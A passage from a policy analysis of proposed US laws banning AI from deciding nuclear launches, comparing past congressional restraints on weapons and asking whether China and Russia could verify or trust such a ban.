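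Whistleblowers matter most in the most secret programs. An engineer who finds that a warning program can send a launch order may report it to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but not to a newspaper. A clear prohibition helps the engineer a great deal, because without one there is only a disagreement about policy to report. The word "should" in Section 1638 leaves the engineer in roughly that position.

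Finally, American officers must refuse plainly unlawful orders. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that if a president gave an illegal order to launch, he would say so and look for a lawful alternative. But military law presumes that orders are lawful, and according to the Congressional Research Service, commanders are trained to transmit and carry out a president's nuclear order. If the Justice Department has advised that the restraint is unconstitutional, an officer who refuses to switch on the system has to trust their own reading of the Constitution over that of the government's lawyers.

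Automation also removes this last check, because the system launches without a crew that could refuse the order. The only officers who could still refuse are those who install the system, test it and turn it on.

### Building a launch system versus using one

These points favor a ban on building an automated launch system over a ban on using one, because many more people would have to go along with breaking the ban on building. The table roughly compares the two.

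| Stage | Likely time | Who would have to cooperate | What could stop a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and contracts | Years | Budget officials, lawyers, contractors, engineers | A funding bar, auditors, appropriators, a suit by one chamber |
| Testing and connection to real weapons | Months | Strategic Command, testers, safety officials | Inspectors general, hearings, whistleblowers |
| Switching the system on | Hours or days | The president, the secretary and a few commanders | An officer's refusal |
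| Launch | Minutes | Nobody, if the system works as designed | Nothing in law |

The president's constitutional argument is also weaker at the earlier stages. The country is not under attack while a contractor writes a proposal, so the president can't easily claim that its survival depends on ignoring Congress. That claim is much stronger if the system already exists. Deeks and Waxman add that it would be hard to build a machine that worked only in the rare emergencies in which the Constitution might allow a president to override the ban.

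The argument is convincing for a system that launches missiles without crews, because it would require new equipment at launch sites across several states and aboard submarines. It is less convincing for software. The Pentagon is already interested in AI that detects attacks, suggests responses and speeds up the delivery of orders. Each has a lawful purpose and its own budget. Connecting them so that a warning produces a valid order to human crews might take a small team a few months, without any contract whose title revealed the project.

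A president could also move money between accounts. In 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a border wall, so he shifted billions of dollars to it from the Pentagon's budget. The Supreme Court let some of that spending go ahead while the lawsuits continued. His lawyers relied on general laws that allow transfers, and an explicit bar on using any federal money for the wall would have left them less room. Such a bar would not help much against a project that cost almost nothing.

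A development ban would therefore work best if it covered the connection itself. Congress could forbid spending to design, test or install anything able to issue an authenticated launch order without a person deciding on that launch at the time. This wording would not restrict warning and planning software, but it would cover a few lines of code as well as a new missile silo. Inspectors would still have to find the code, but they would know where to look, because every launch order has to pass through a small number of closely guarded systems. The Senate committee's clause arguably covers none of this design, testing or installation, because it applies only to "use".

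## Earlier laws that restrained American weapons, and how rivals responded

Since the 1980s, Congress has passed several laws limiting what a president could do with weapons, twice while Moscow was also restraining its own weapons. None closely resembles a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but they are the best evidence of how much a rival cares about what Congress enacts. The table also includes New Zealand's law, for comparison with another democracy.

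| Law | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite test ban | Testing a weapon against objects in space | December 1985 to 1988 | The House voted not to extend it, after the Pentagon had dropped the weapon |
| Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment | Underground nuclear tests | October 1992 to May 1998 | Indian nuclear tests triggered its exit clause |
| Spratt-Furse amendment | Research on new warheads below five kilotons | 1993 to 2003 | Congress repealed it |
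| Missile floor | Cutting deployed intercontinental missiles below 400 | Since fiscal 2017 | Still in force |
| New Zealand's nuclear-free act | Nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships in the country | Since 1987 | Still in force |

### The ban on anti-satellite tests

By 1983 the Soviet Union had a working anti-satellite weapon, an interceptor that entered orbit, maneuvered close to its target and exploded. The Soviets had tested it at least 18 times, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*. The United States had abandoned an earlier system in the 1970s and was developing a small homing missile to be launched from an F-15 fighter.

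In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced a moratorium, but Moscow gave up little by doing so. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, a hostile account from the time, points out that the American missile's first test flights were due later that year. A halt in 1983 would have left the Soviets with a tested weapon and the Americans with a prototype. Moscow had also ignored an American offer of a moratorium in 1978.

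The House voted in May 1984 to forbid American tests in space, but the law for fiscal 1985 let the president test an anti-satellite missile against an object in space after certifying, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate strict limits on such weapons. Reagan sent Congress the certification on August 20, 1985, as the White House (1985) announced, and on September 13 an F-15 destroyed an aging American research satellite. The president could in effect waive the restriction himself. Less than two years later, the White House's *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987) argued that limits on these weapons would be very difficult to verify, and in some cases impossible, which casts doubt on how hard the administration had tried to negotiate them.

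In December 1985 Congress used a catchall spending bill for fiscal 1986 to ban further weapons tests against objects in space. Under the ban's reciprocity clause, the United States could test again if the Soviet Union did. Peace Magazine called the result a freeze that would last unless Moscow ended its moratorium or Congress changed the law.

The Reagan administration strongly opposed the ban but obeyed it. It had put two targets into orbit for its next test but could not fire at them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*. The Pentagon looked for a way around the text and planned to aim the missile at the heat of a star instead of a satellite. By May 1987 it had conducted several tests against empty points in space. But the White House conceded that only tests against real objects would show whether the weapon worked, so the loophole was of limited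 use.

The best evidence that Moscow cared about the statute itself is a 1986 statement by Novosti, an official Soviet press agency. It condemned "the efforts to make Congress lift its ban" and warned that the Soviet Union would end its own moratorium if the United States tested against a target in space. But the United States had already done that in September 1985, and the Soviet moratorium had survived. The moratorium was more than two years older than the ban, so the ban can't have caused it. The ban may have helped prolong the moratorium, since Moscow could overlook one American test more easily than a series. Novosti's statement doesn't settle whether it did, because a Soviet agency would have welcomed any obstacle to Reagan's space weapons.

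Reagan's officials thought the Soviet Union was holding back because "tying our hands" served Moscow's purposes. On this view, the reciprocity clause let Moscow keep Congress from allowing the United States to finish its own weapon, just by not testing one that already worked. That criticism is fair, but it also implies that Soviet officials expected the ban to hold against a president who wanted to be rid of it.

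By 1988 the Pentagon had given up on the anti-satellite missile. Representative Lawrence Coughlin blamed opposition in Congress and numerous development problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. The House then voted 205 to 197 against making the ban permanent, but refused, by 212 to 195, to give the Air Force $100 million for a ground-based weapon. The law's effect is hard to separate from the technical problems, because engineers can't easily fix a weapon they aren't allowed to test.

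### The nuclear test law of 1992

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in October 1991. President Boris Yeltsin continued the halt for Russia but ordered preparations to resume testing if the United States did not join, according to Peace Magazine. France stopped testing in April 1992, apparently surprising its own military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). France also promised to continue its halt if others stopped too, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Yeltsin's Ominous Move to Resume Nuclear Testing*.

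In June the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year pause in American nuclear tests that would end if any former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters. The version that became law came from Senators Mark Hatfield, a Republican, and James Exon and George Mitchell, both Democrats. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, but its supporters had attached it to a bill that funded the Supercollider, a physics project in his home state of Texas, and it was an election year. He signed the bill on October 2, according to The Independent.

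U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) divided the following years into three periods:

- Until July 1, 1993, the United States could not conduct any underground nuclear test.
- From then until the end of September 1996, it could conduct up to 15 tests, with no more than five in any reporting period.
- After September 30, 1996, it could conduct none "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

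Before any test in the second period, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block the plan. This was a weak check because the president could veto the resolution. The technical conditions were stricter: the United States could test only warheads with newly installed safety features, with narrow exceptions for reliability tests and British tests. The law also barred money for any other nuclear test in any fiscal year and required the president to plan for a worldwide test ban by September 30, 1996.

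In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in the meeting, writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that the only new safety feature they proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine warheads, which the Navy had already rejected, and that they seemed to have no specific worries about reliability. O'Leary was not convinced. One laboratory director then suggested, as von Hippel remembers it, that the laboratories could do without testing if they kept the same funding.

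Clinton sided with O'Leary against the secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On July 3 he announced that the pause would continue. The laboratories got a costly program of computer modeling and experiments in place of tests, and the Energy Department's weapons budget eventually rose above its Cold War level.

The law permitted 15 tests and the United States conducted none, so from July 1993 the halt was the president's choice. But the statute had made that choice easier, because officials who wanted to test had to meet conditions that their own proposals didn't satisfy. The money also gave the laboratories less reason to fight the decision in Congress.

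### How Russia, China and France responded

On October 19, 1992, Yeltsin extended Russia's halt to nuclear testing until July 1, 1993, the day Congress had set for the American pause to end. His decree gives the American and French halts as a reason, according to the translation by JPRS (1992), a US government service that followed the foreign press. Days earlier, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev had told journalists that whether Russia tested again would depend on Washington.

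Viktor Mikhaylov, the atomic energy minister, complained that the Americans wanted another 15 or 16 explosions after the pause, which could leave Russia "hopelessly behind", but said that Russia could wait longer if they extended the pause. His ministry was preparing two or three tests for the second half of 1993 in case the United States resumed. Farley reported in Time that Yeltsin sent the White House much the same warning in 1993, before the pause ran out.

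This is the clearest case of a rival fitting its conduct to the terms of an American statute. Moscow may not have cared whether the pause was a law, though. Russian officials talked about dates and numbers of tests, and they might have responded the same way if Bush had announced a nine-month pause in a speech. But Bush would never have announced one by choice. The law restrained an unwilling government, as in the worked example, and Moscow planned as if Bush would obey it.

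Russia also had its own reasons to stop. Public anger in Kazakhstan had closed its main test site, and after protests abroad it had conducted only one more test in the Arctic, in October 1990. Its halt was already a year old when Bush signed the law. Almost two weeks after the signing, a Russian press report on Grachev's briefing still omitted the American halt. It stated that France was the only other leading nuclear power to have stopped testing, and a Moscow newspaper had to correct it.

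China kept testing, though its official news agency, Xinhua, had reported the law's main terms when the Senate voted in September 1992. In June 1993 a group of American arms control experts went to Beijing to discuss the law and a possible test ban with about 25 Chinese specialists, many of them from the nuclear weapons program. The hosts expected the talks to stay out of the press. NRDC's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) records the talks and is franker than an official statement would have been. But the Chinese speakers were scientists and analysts giving their own views, and did not decide when China would test.

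One of them welcomed the law as a great change in American policy but thought Congress had left itself a way out because Americans disagreed among themselves. The speaker pointed out that a senior Pentagon official had told the House that testing would have to continue after the pause. The speaker also thought Washington and Moscow had changed their positions so often that only three to five years of experience would show whether they meant what they said. Another participant asked why Clinton had missed the law's March deadline for a report.

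The Chinese specialists knew the law well, which made them more suspicious of it. They objected most to the reciprocity clause. The United States had conducted about 1,000 tests and China 38, so they thought Washington should stop testing first, without conditions. They also saw no reason why Americans should set the timetable for everyone.

Clinton warned in July 1993 that if another nation tested, he would tell the Energy Department to prepare for tests and would ask Congress to approve them. China tested on October 5. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, urged the administration not to carry out the threat, and the United States did not test. It extended its pause in testing in March 1994. China tested in June and October, and Clinton extended the pause again in January 1995, according to a Congressional Research Service chronology (2003). France conducted six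 final tests in 1995 and 1996.

China's testing schedule seems to have followed its own technical needs. The specialists in Beijing had said they needed a few more tests for a safer explosive and might not finish by 1996. They had also said China would stop only if every nuclear power pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. But China stopped testing on July 29, 1996, without that pledge and two months before the deadline in the American law.

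The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on September 24, 1996, influenced China more directly than the statute did. But Clinton's goal of a treaty by that September came from the statute, so Congress may have influenced China indirectly by giving the negotiators a target date.

### The trigger, and Trump's order to resume testing

The final ban began on schedule and lasted less than 20 months. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 ended it under the law's terms, and the law has no procedure for restoring it. The sentence imposing the ban is still in the U.S. Code, where Congress restated it word for word in 2013, but it has not forbidden anything since 1998. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

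The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. For most of that time its restraint has rested on an executive pledge, which lasted because the laboratories learned to do without tests and because other countries stood to gain more than the United States from resuming them. The law doesn't account for all three decades of restraint, but it helped prevent tests in the first years, when much of the American government wanted to test and the alternative to testing did not yet exist.

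In October 2025 President Trump directed the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. Later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clarify whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Under the 1992 ban, he would have needed a vote in Congress to conduct nuclear explosions, but the ban was no longer in force because India had triggered its exit clause in 1998.

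President Vladimir Putin responded within days by telling officials to draw up proposals on preparing for tests. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other states would do the same and use them to catch up.

In July 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about nuclear testing an alarming signal, according to the state broadcaster RT (*Захарова назвала тревожным сигналом заявления США о возможных ядерных испытаниях*, 2026). In September it said that American preparations for tests would force Russia to respond (RT, *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares*, 2026). That month the Moscow newspaper Kommersant described the voluntary halt to testing as in doubt (*Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026).

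Russia based these complaints on the test ban treaty, although it had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The American statute would not have helped Russia's case because it no longer restrained anyone. Congress has not tried to revive the ban. According to *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (Liang, 2026), some Republican Senate offices considered language to improve readiness for extremely low-yield tests, but the Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing in June 2026.

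### The ban on small warheads

The Spratt-Furse amendment, part of the defense act for fiscal 1994, resembles a law on nuclear AI in that it restrained work foreigners can't easily see. Sponsored by House Democrats John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, the amendment declared it US policy "not to conduct research and development" that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb (Congressional Research Service, 2018). It also forbade the secretary of energy to conduct such research. Its supporters feared that small warheads would tempt a president to use them.

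The government appears to have obeyed the ban. Kucia reports in *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* that the George W. Bush administration asked Congress to repeal it in March 2003, complaining that it had "negatively affected" American efforts against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the ban may not have stopped much that the armed forces wanted. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that makes warheads, told the Senate that there was no military requirement for a new weapon. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the administration wanted only "a study," according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*.

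Spratt acknowledged in the Congressional Record that the administration had "basically won that argument", since both the House and Senate bills allowed the research. Congress lifted the ban later in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*. As a compromise, it still required the Energy Department to get specific authorization before moving from research to engineering a low-yield weapon.

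In 2018 Congress authorized a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and loosened the rule, so that the energy secretary now only has to make a specific request for funds. The fiscal 2025 act barred retiring that warhead, 31 years after Congress had banned research on small warheads, and each change along the way was lawful and public.

Neither Russia nor China is known to have treated the ban as a reason for restraint. According to AIP, a senator argued during the repeal debate that no nation had developed lower-yield weapons while the ban was in force. That is weak evidence that the ban influenced other countries, because outsiders could not see into Russian or Chinese laboratories, and Russia already had a large stock of short-range nuclear weapons. The Trump administration justified the 2018 warhead by pointing to Russia's smaller weapons, so if the law was meant to set an example,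 Russia did not follow it.

### The floor of 400 missiles

The missile floor limits the president's ability to make reductions. The bill now before the Senate would reinforce the floor and forbid lowering the missiles' alert level, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. Another section would require congressional oversight of any proposed cut in nuclear forces.

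The floor has lasted because its supporters are determined. The missiles are in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, whose members of Congress want to keep the bases and the jobs, and the Air Force wants to keep the missiles. The law has also rarely constrained anyone, because the Pentagon had already planned to deploy 400 missiles. A rival can safely assume that the floor will hold, but mainly because it knows these supporters would defend it.

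The floor on missile numbers may help American negotiators, who can tell Moscow that they have no authority to offer fewer missiles. It is less helpful to a nuclear AI law, because it keeps missiles in fixed silos on constant alert. A president would feel the most pressure to launch these missiles before an attack destroyed them, and that pressure is the usual argument for automating the decision.

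### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

New Zealand's 1987 act keeps nuclear weapons out of the country and nuclear-powered ships out of its ports. The prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, and offenders face up to ten years in prison. The act most affected an ally, the United States, which refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons and had suspended its defense commitment to New Zealand in 1986.

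That was a year before the act passed, so Washington was reacting to the government's policy rather than to the law. The law's value became clear later, when the National Party, which had opposed the ban, promised in 1990 to keep it and did so after winning that year's election. No government since has repealed the act, and in 2016 an American destroyer visited on New Zealand's terms. New Zealand voters knew and cared about the law, while few Americans know or care about any clause in a defense act.

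### What the reciprocity clauses did

The anti-satellite ban and the 1992 test law both made American restraint conditional on the conduct of other countries. This condition gives a rival something to lose, which an unconditional restraint does not. Under the anti-satellite ban, a Soviet test would have allowed the United States to resume its own tests, so Moscow had a reason to keep its moratorium.

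The clauses also made the laws easier to pass, because members of Congress could deny that they were restricting only their own country. At the Beijing meeting, one of the Americans conceded that the Chinese objection was right about fairness but said all the nuclear powers would probably have to stop together.

The 1992 clause was badly designed because it let any foreign state end the ban by testing. India's tests released the United States from a restraint that mattered mostly to Russia and China, neither of which had tested since the ban began. The House's version, which named the former Soviet republics, would have avoided this flaw but would not have covered China.

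Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight other nuclear-armed states has a 2 percent chance of testing in any year, independently of the others. If a test by any of them can trigger the clause, the chance that the ban lasts ten years is 0.98^80, or about 20 percent. If only Russia and China can trigger it, the chance is about 67 percent.

The 1992 clause also lifted the ban permanently after a single test. Congress could have suspended the ban for a year instead, or required a new vote before the United States tested. Clinton's conduct in 1993 suggests a softer response can work, since he did not answer eight Chinese tests with an American one, and China eventually stopped testing.

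A reciprocity clause also needs an event that everyone can recognize. Instruments around the world can detect most nuclear explosions, but governments disagree about the smallest ones. Washington alleges that China is conducting secret tests, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in 2026 to learn how to detect a nuclear blast muffled by being set off underground in this way. If the 1992 ban were still in force, a president could use that allegation to declare the ban over.

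The problem would be much worse for AI. Suppose Congress banned automated nuclear launch unless a foreign state adopted it. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test, but they couldn't show that China had let software decide on a launch, so the ban would depend on an intelligence assessment written by people who work for the president. An administration that wanted to automate launch could use suspicions like General Cotton's about China and Russia as a legal excuse.

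The Senate committee's 2026 clause has no reciprocity condition. That gives China less reason to show restraint, but it also means an accusation against China cannot end the American ban. If negotiators need such a condition to win votes, they could name the states it covers and require Congress to vote before the ban lapses.

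## What rivals can see, and whether they believe it

Anyone can read Section 1638, the Senate's 2026 bill and the transcripts of open hearings on nuclear forces online. Very few people can examine the software in American nuclear command and control, and China and Russia have no lawful way to do so. They have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the United States obeys a law on nuclear AI.

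### What an analyst abroad can check

| Public source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | The cost of each missile, submarine and warhead program | Classified programs, and software bought as part of something larger |
| Contract notices | The company, the price and a rough purpose | What the code does |
| Missile flight tests | Whether the missile works | Whether a person or a program would give the order |
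| Audits and inspector general reports | Delays, cost overruns and general weaknesses | Most findings about nuclear command |
| Hearings | What commanders will say under oath | The closed session afterward |

Spending is the best documented of these. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the Senate bill lists $4.6 billion for a new land-based missile and $3.9 billion for the Trident submarine missile. It lists nothing for AI in nuclear command, but that is weak evidence that the bill funds none, because launch software could be a small part of a communications upgrade.

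Analysts can learn more from contract notices when a project needs new equipment. Refitting hundreds of missile silos to launch without crews would require construction and job advertisements in several states, and satellites could photograph some of the activity. A software update leaves almost no such trace. Flight tests are easy to observe, and under a 1988 agreement Washington and Moscow notify each other before launching long-range missiles. But a test doesn't reveal how a wartime order would reach the crew.

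The Pentagon's inspector general publishes many reports in full, but may release only a title or a redacted summary for the most sensitive ones. Members of Congress could then read that a command had bypassed a safeguard, while an analyst in Beijing would learn only that an evaluation had taken place.

An empty search is more reassuring when a hidden system would probably have left a visible trace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the United States has no automatic launch system, and its analysts search for a year and find nothing. If such a system would leave a visible trace only 10 percent of the time, the empty search raises that chance to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.63. If the system needed new equipment and would leave a trace 80 percent of the time, the same search would raise it to 0.88. The rival in the earlier example needed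 0.67, which requires a 25 percent chance of a trace. Rivals can therefore believe a ban on equipment more easily than a ban on software, even if the Pentagon obeys both equally well.

### When a person has minutes to approve

Even a rival that knew the full procedure might doubt that a human was really in control. A president who approves a model's first recommendation after four minutes would satisfy nearly every American text on human control. Only the 2022 pledge also covers how the president was informed, and an officer might meet that requirement by glancing at the model's report before passing it on.

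The test in these texts is whether a person acted, partly because lawyers can establish that from a record. It is much harder to establish whether the person had enough time and independent information to choose differently.

A second review of intelligence can catch an AI error. In October 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, relayed a CNN report that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to act when an officer reviewed the intelligence again and discovered that AI had helped produce it. The officer had time for that review, but a president facing a missile warning might not.

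In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a computer's warning of incoming American missiles. He correctly reported it as a false alarm. If he had passed the warning on as genuine and his superiors had ordered a strike, people would still have made every decision.

A more useful measure would be how often commanders reject a machine's advice in exercises. If they approve all 200 recommendations, including several that the organizers deliberately made wrong, their control is nominal. Section 1653 of the Senate bill would require exercises that could produce such figures for weapon systems. Publishing them would give a rival real evidence about human control, though it might also show an enemy how easily false data could mislead American officers.

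### What China and Russia have promised or refused since Lima

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments do not appear to have agreed on any more specific text about nuclear AI since then. China and Russia have also avoided firmer promises at the United Nations.

On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting. It isn't legally binding. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from a school of international studies in Singapore, reports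 the reasons:

- Russia voted no, arguing that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first.
- The United States, France and the United Kingdom voted no because the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command.
- China abstained but gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear states.
- Pakistan abstained, partly because the text dealt only with command systems and left out other ways in which AI could affect nuclear risk.

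The three Western governments promised human control in 2022 but have now voted against a resolution demanding it. Their position is consistent, since the resolution covers whole systems and they want AI in some of them. But a suspicious reader in Moscow or Beijing could easily cite the vote as a reason to doubt their promise.

The United States also reversed its position on a broader resolution about military AI, voting for one version in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said the text risked leading to centralized global control of the technology. Nothing in American law had changed between the two votes. The reversal gives foreign ministries a recent example of how quickly an executive position can change.

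In February 2026 a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced another non-binding declaration. About a third of the countries attending endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

Talks between Washington and Beijing went further, although the two sides often described them differently. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS reviewed the summit. Trump said he had also discussed nuclear arms control with Xi, but Chinese statements did not confirm this, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

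The American and Chinese accounts matched better in September, when Xi visited the White House. Both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in almost the same words (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's account added that AI must stay under human control, which reminded Lonergan of the Lima statement (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Lonergan also points out that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

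The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without "a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported in its Russian-language account that Xi made a more general call for AI always to remain under human control.

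Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons but promises less about each decision, because a person can be involved without being in control. It is also a weaker record than the one from Lima, where both governments put the same sentence in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

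Russia has no comparable joint statement with the United States. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the draft excluded military uses, according to Kommersant. On December 4 the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

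### How Beijing and Moscow read American promises

Chinese commentators on American military AI watch the executive branch closely. The CCTV program recalled the Lima statement, but set it beside the merchant ship incident and a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" military. A more hopeful commentary by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the May summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue between the two governments. Neither piece is a study of American law, and two commentaries can't represent Chinese opinion. But the Chinese specialists who met American experts in 1993 knew the nuclear test law in detail, so Beijing has people who can read a statute closely when it matters to them.

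In 2017 Congress passed sanctions on Russia that the president could not easily lift without congressional review, and Trump signed them reluctantly. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, wrote on Facebook that Congress had humiliated Trump and that the sanctions would last for decades unless a miracle happened. He compared them with the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1970s law that tied Soviet trade to freedom of emigration, and thought the new law was worse because a president could not suspend it alone.

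Medvedev's reasoning is very close to Martin's argument about veto players, and he had no wish to praise Congress. He checked whether the president could waive the law, found that this power was limited, and concluded that the law would last.

### The Taiwan Relations Act

China has longer experience with the Taiwan Relations Act, which it detests, than with any other American statute. After President Carter announced the end of the defense treaty with Taiwan, Congress found his bill on future relations with the island too weak and strengthened it. The House passed the act by 339 votes to 50 and the Senate by 85 to 4, and Carter signed it in April 1979. It provides that the United States will supply the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability", but doesn't commit the United States to fight.

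The act soon conflicted with an executive pledge. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration told Beijing that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan and intended to reduce them gradually. American officials then told Congress that the act, as law, took precedence over the communiqué, which was a statement of policy. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. The act gave him a legal basis for the sale, but it was not his only reason, since he was losing an election and the planes were built in Texas.

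In this case, a president promised China restraint, and a statute outlasted the promise. This is the best evidence that Beijing should value an American law above a president's word. Seven presidents have held office since Carter, and none has persuaded Congress to repeal the act.

The law that lasted hurt China. Beijing calls it illegal and invalid, and argues that Washington can't use domestic law to escape its promises to another government. After decades of taking that position, Chinese officials would find it awkward to cite a different American statute as a reason for trust.

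The act gives the president wide latitude over what arms to sell and when, and Beijing also tries to influence those choices. In May 2026 it was trying to persuade the White House to delay or cancel a $14 billion arms package, according to an expert at the Atlantic Council. Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". A president can do a good deal for Beijing without asking Congress to amend the act. Chinese lawyers reading a ban on machine launch would presumably look for similar latitude, and would find it in the undefined word "decision".

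China can check whether Washington is carrying out the act, because the US government publishes notices of major arms sales and the aircraft and missiles eventually arrive in Taiwan. The comparison with a ban on launch software is limited because China has nothing similar to count under such a ban.

American arms sales to Taiwan have also disrupted the talks in which Washington might explain such a ban. In July 2024 China suspended consultations on arms control and nonproliferation because of the sales.

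### Congress as a brake, or as an opponent

A rival could conclude from this history that Congress acts as a brake, so whatever it enacts lasts longer than a president's policy. A rival could also conclude that Congress is hostile and changeable, so its laws last when they hurt rivals but not when they help them. The table compares some of the laws that Moscow and Beijing know best.

| Law | Effect on the rival | How long it lasted |
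|---|---|---|
| Jackson-Vanik amendment | Restricted Moscow's trade | 1975 to 2012 |
| Taiwan Relations Act | Supports arms sales that Beijing opposes | Since 1979 |
| Russia sanctions law | Restricts Moscow's trade and finance | Since 2017 |
| Ban on anti-satellite tests | Held back an American weapon | 1985 to 1988 |
| Nuclear test law | Held back American tests | 1992 to 1998 |
| Ban on research into small warheads | Held back new American weapons | 1993 to 2003 |

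The pattern favors the second conclusion. President Clinton found Russia in compliance with Jackson-Vanik's emigration rules in 1994, yet Congress kept Russia under the amendment for another 18 years. The act that lifted the restrictions also imposed new sanctions.

But the list is short, and the restraints did not all end because of hostility. India's tests, for example, ended the nuclear test law. The executive branch obeyed the restraints while they were in force, so they seem to have worked for a few years at a time, which is useful to a rival planning for the next few years.

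The 2026 Senate bill also supports the hostile reading. The committee that wrote its ban on machine launch also authorized two new theater-range nuclear weapons and added $250 million for a nuclear cruise missile, although the regular budget request included no money for it. A Chinese reader who believes that Congress wants more nuclear weapons has good evidence, and one clause about AI won't change that belief.

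A ban on machine launch may escape the pattern because it isn't a concession to anyone. Many members of Congress could win votes by being tough on China, but few could by arguing that a computer should start a nuclear war. If the ban survives for decades, the most likely reason is that nobody cares enough to repeal it. That would be reassuring in quiet times, but it would be weak evidence of how Congress would vote during a scare.

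### What other nuclear states have enacted

No other nuclear-armed state appears to have passed a law that forbids AI to decide on a nuclear launch. In Britain, a House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to work toward an international ban on AI in nuclear command, but ministers relied on their existing policy of human political control. Russia sets out its nuclear doctrine in a presidential decree, which the president can replace without a vote, as he did in November 2024. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first has been government policy since 1964, but American officials often question it, much as Chinese officials question American pledges.

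North Korea has legislated in the opposite direction. A 2022 law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided beforehand, if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" may mean that officers already have their orders. It is meant to convince rivals that North Korea would retaliate even after its leader's death, which is the same reason Schelling gave for an automatic response. North Korea's parliament approves whatever the leader wants, so the law adds little to his word, and rivals take it seriously because it suits his interests.

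### Making a law easier to read abroad

The simplest way Congress could help foreigners judge whether the Pentagon is obeying a restraint is to require a public letter each year. The secretary of defense and the head of Strategic Command would both certify in it that no system can issue a valid launch order unless a person has decided on that launch at the time. Rivals would notice if the letter failed to appear or its wording changed.

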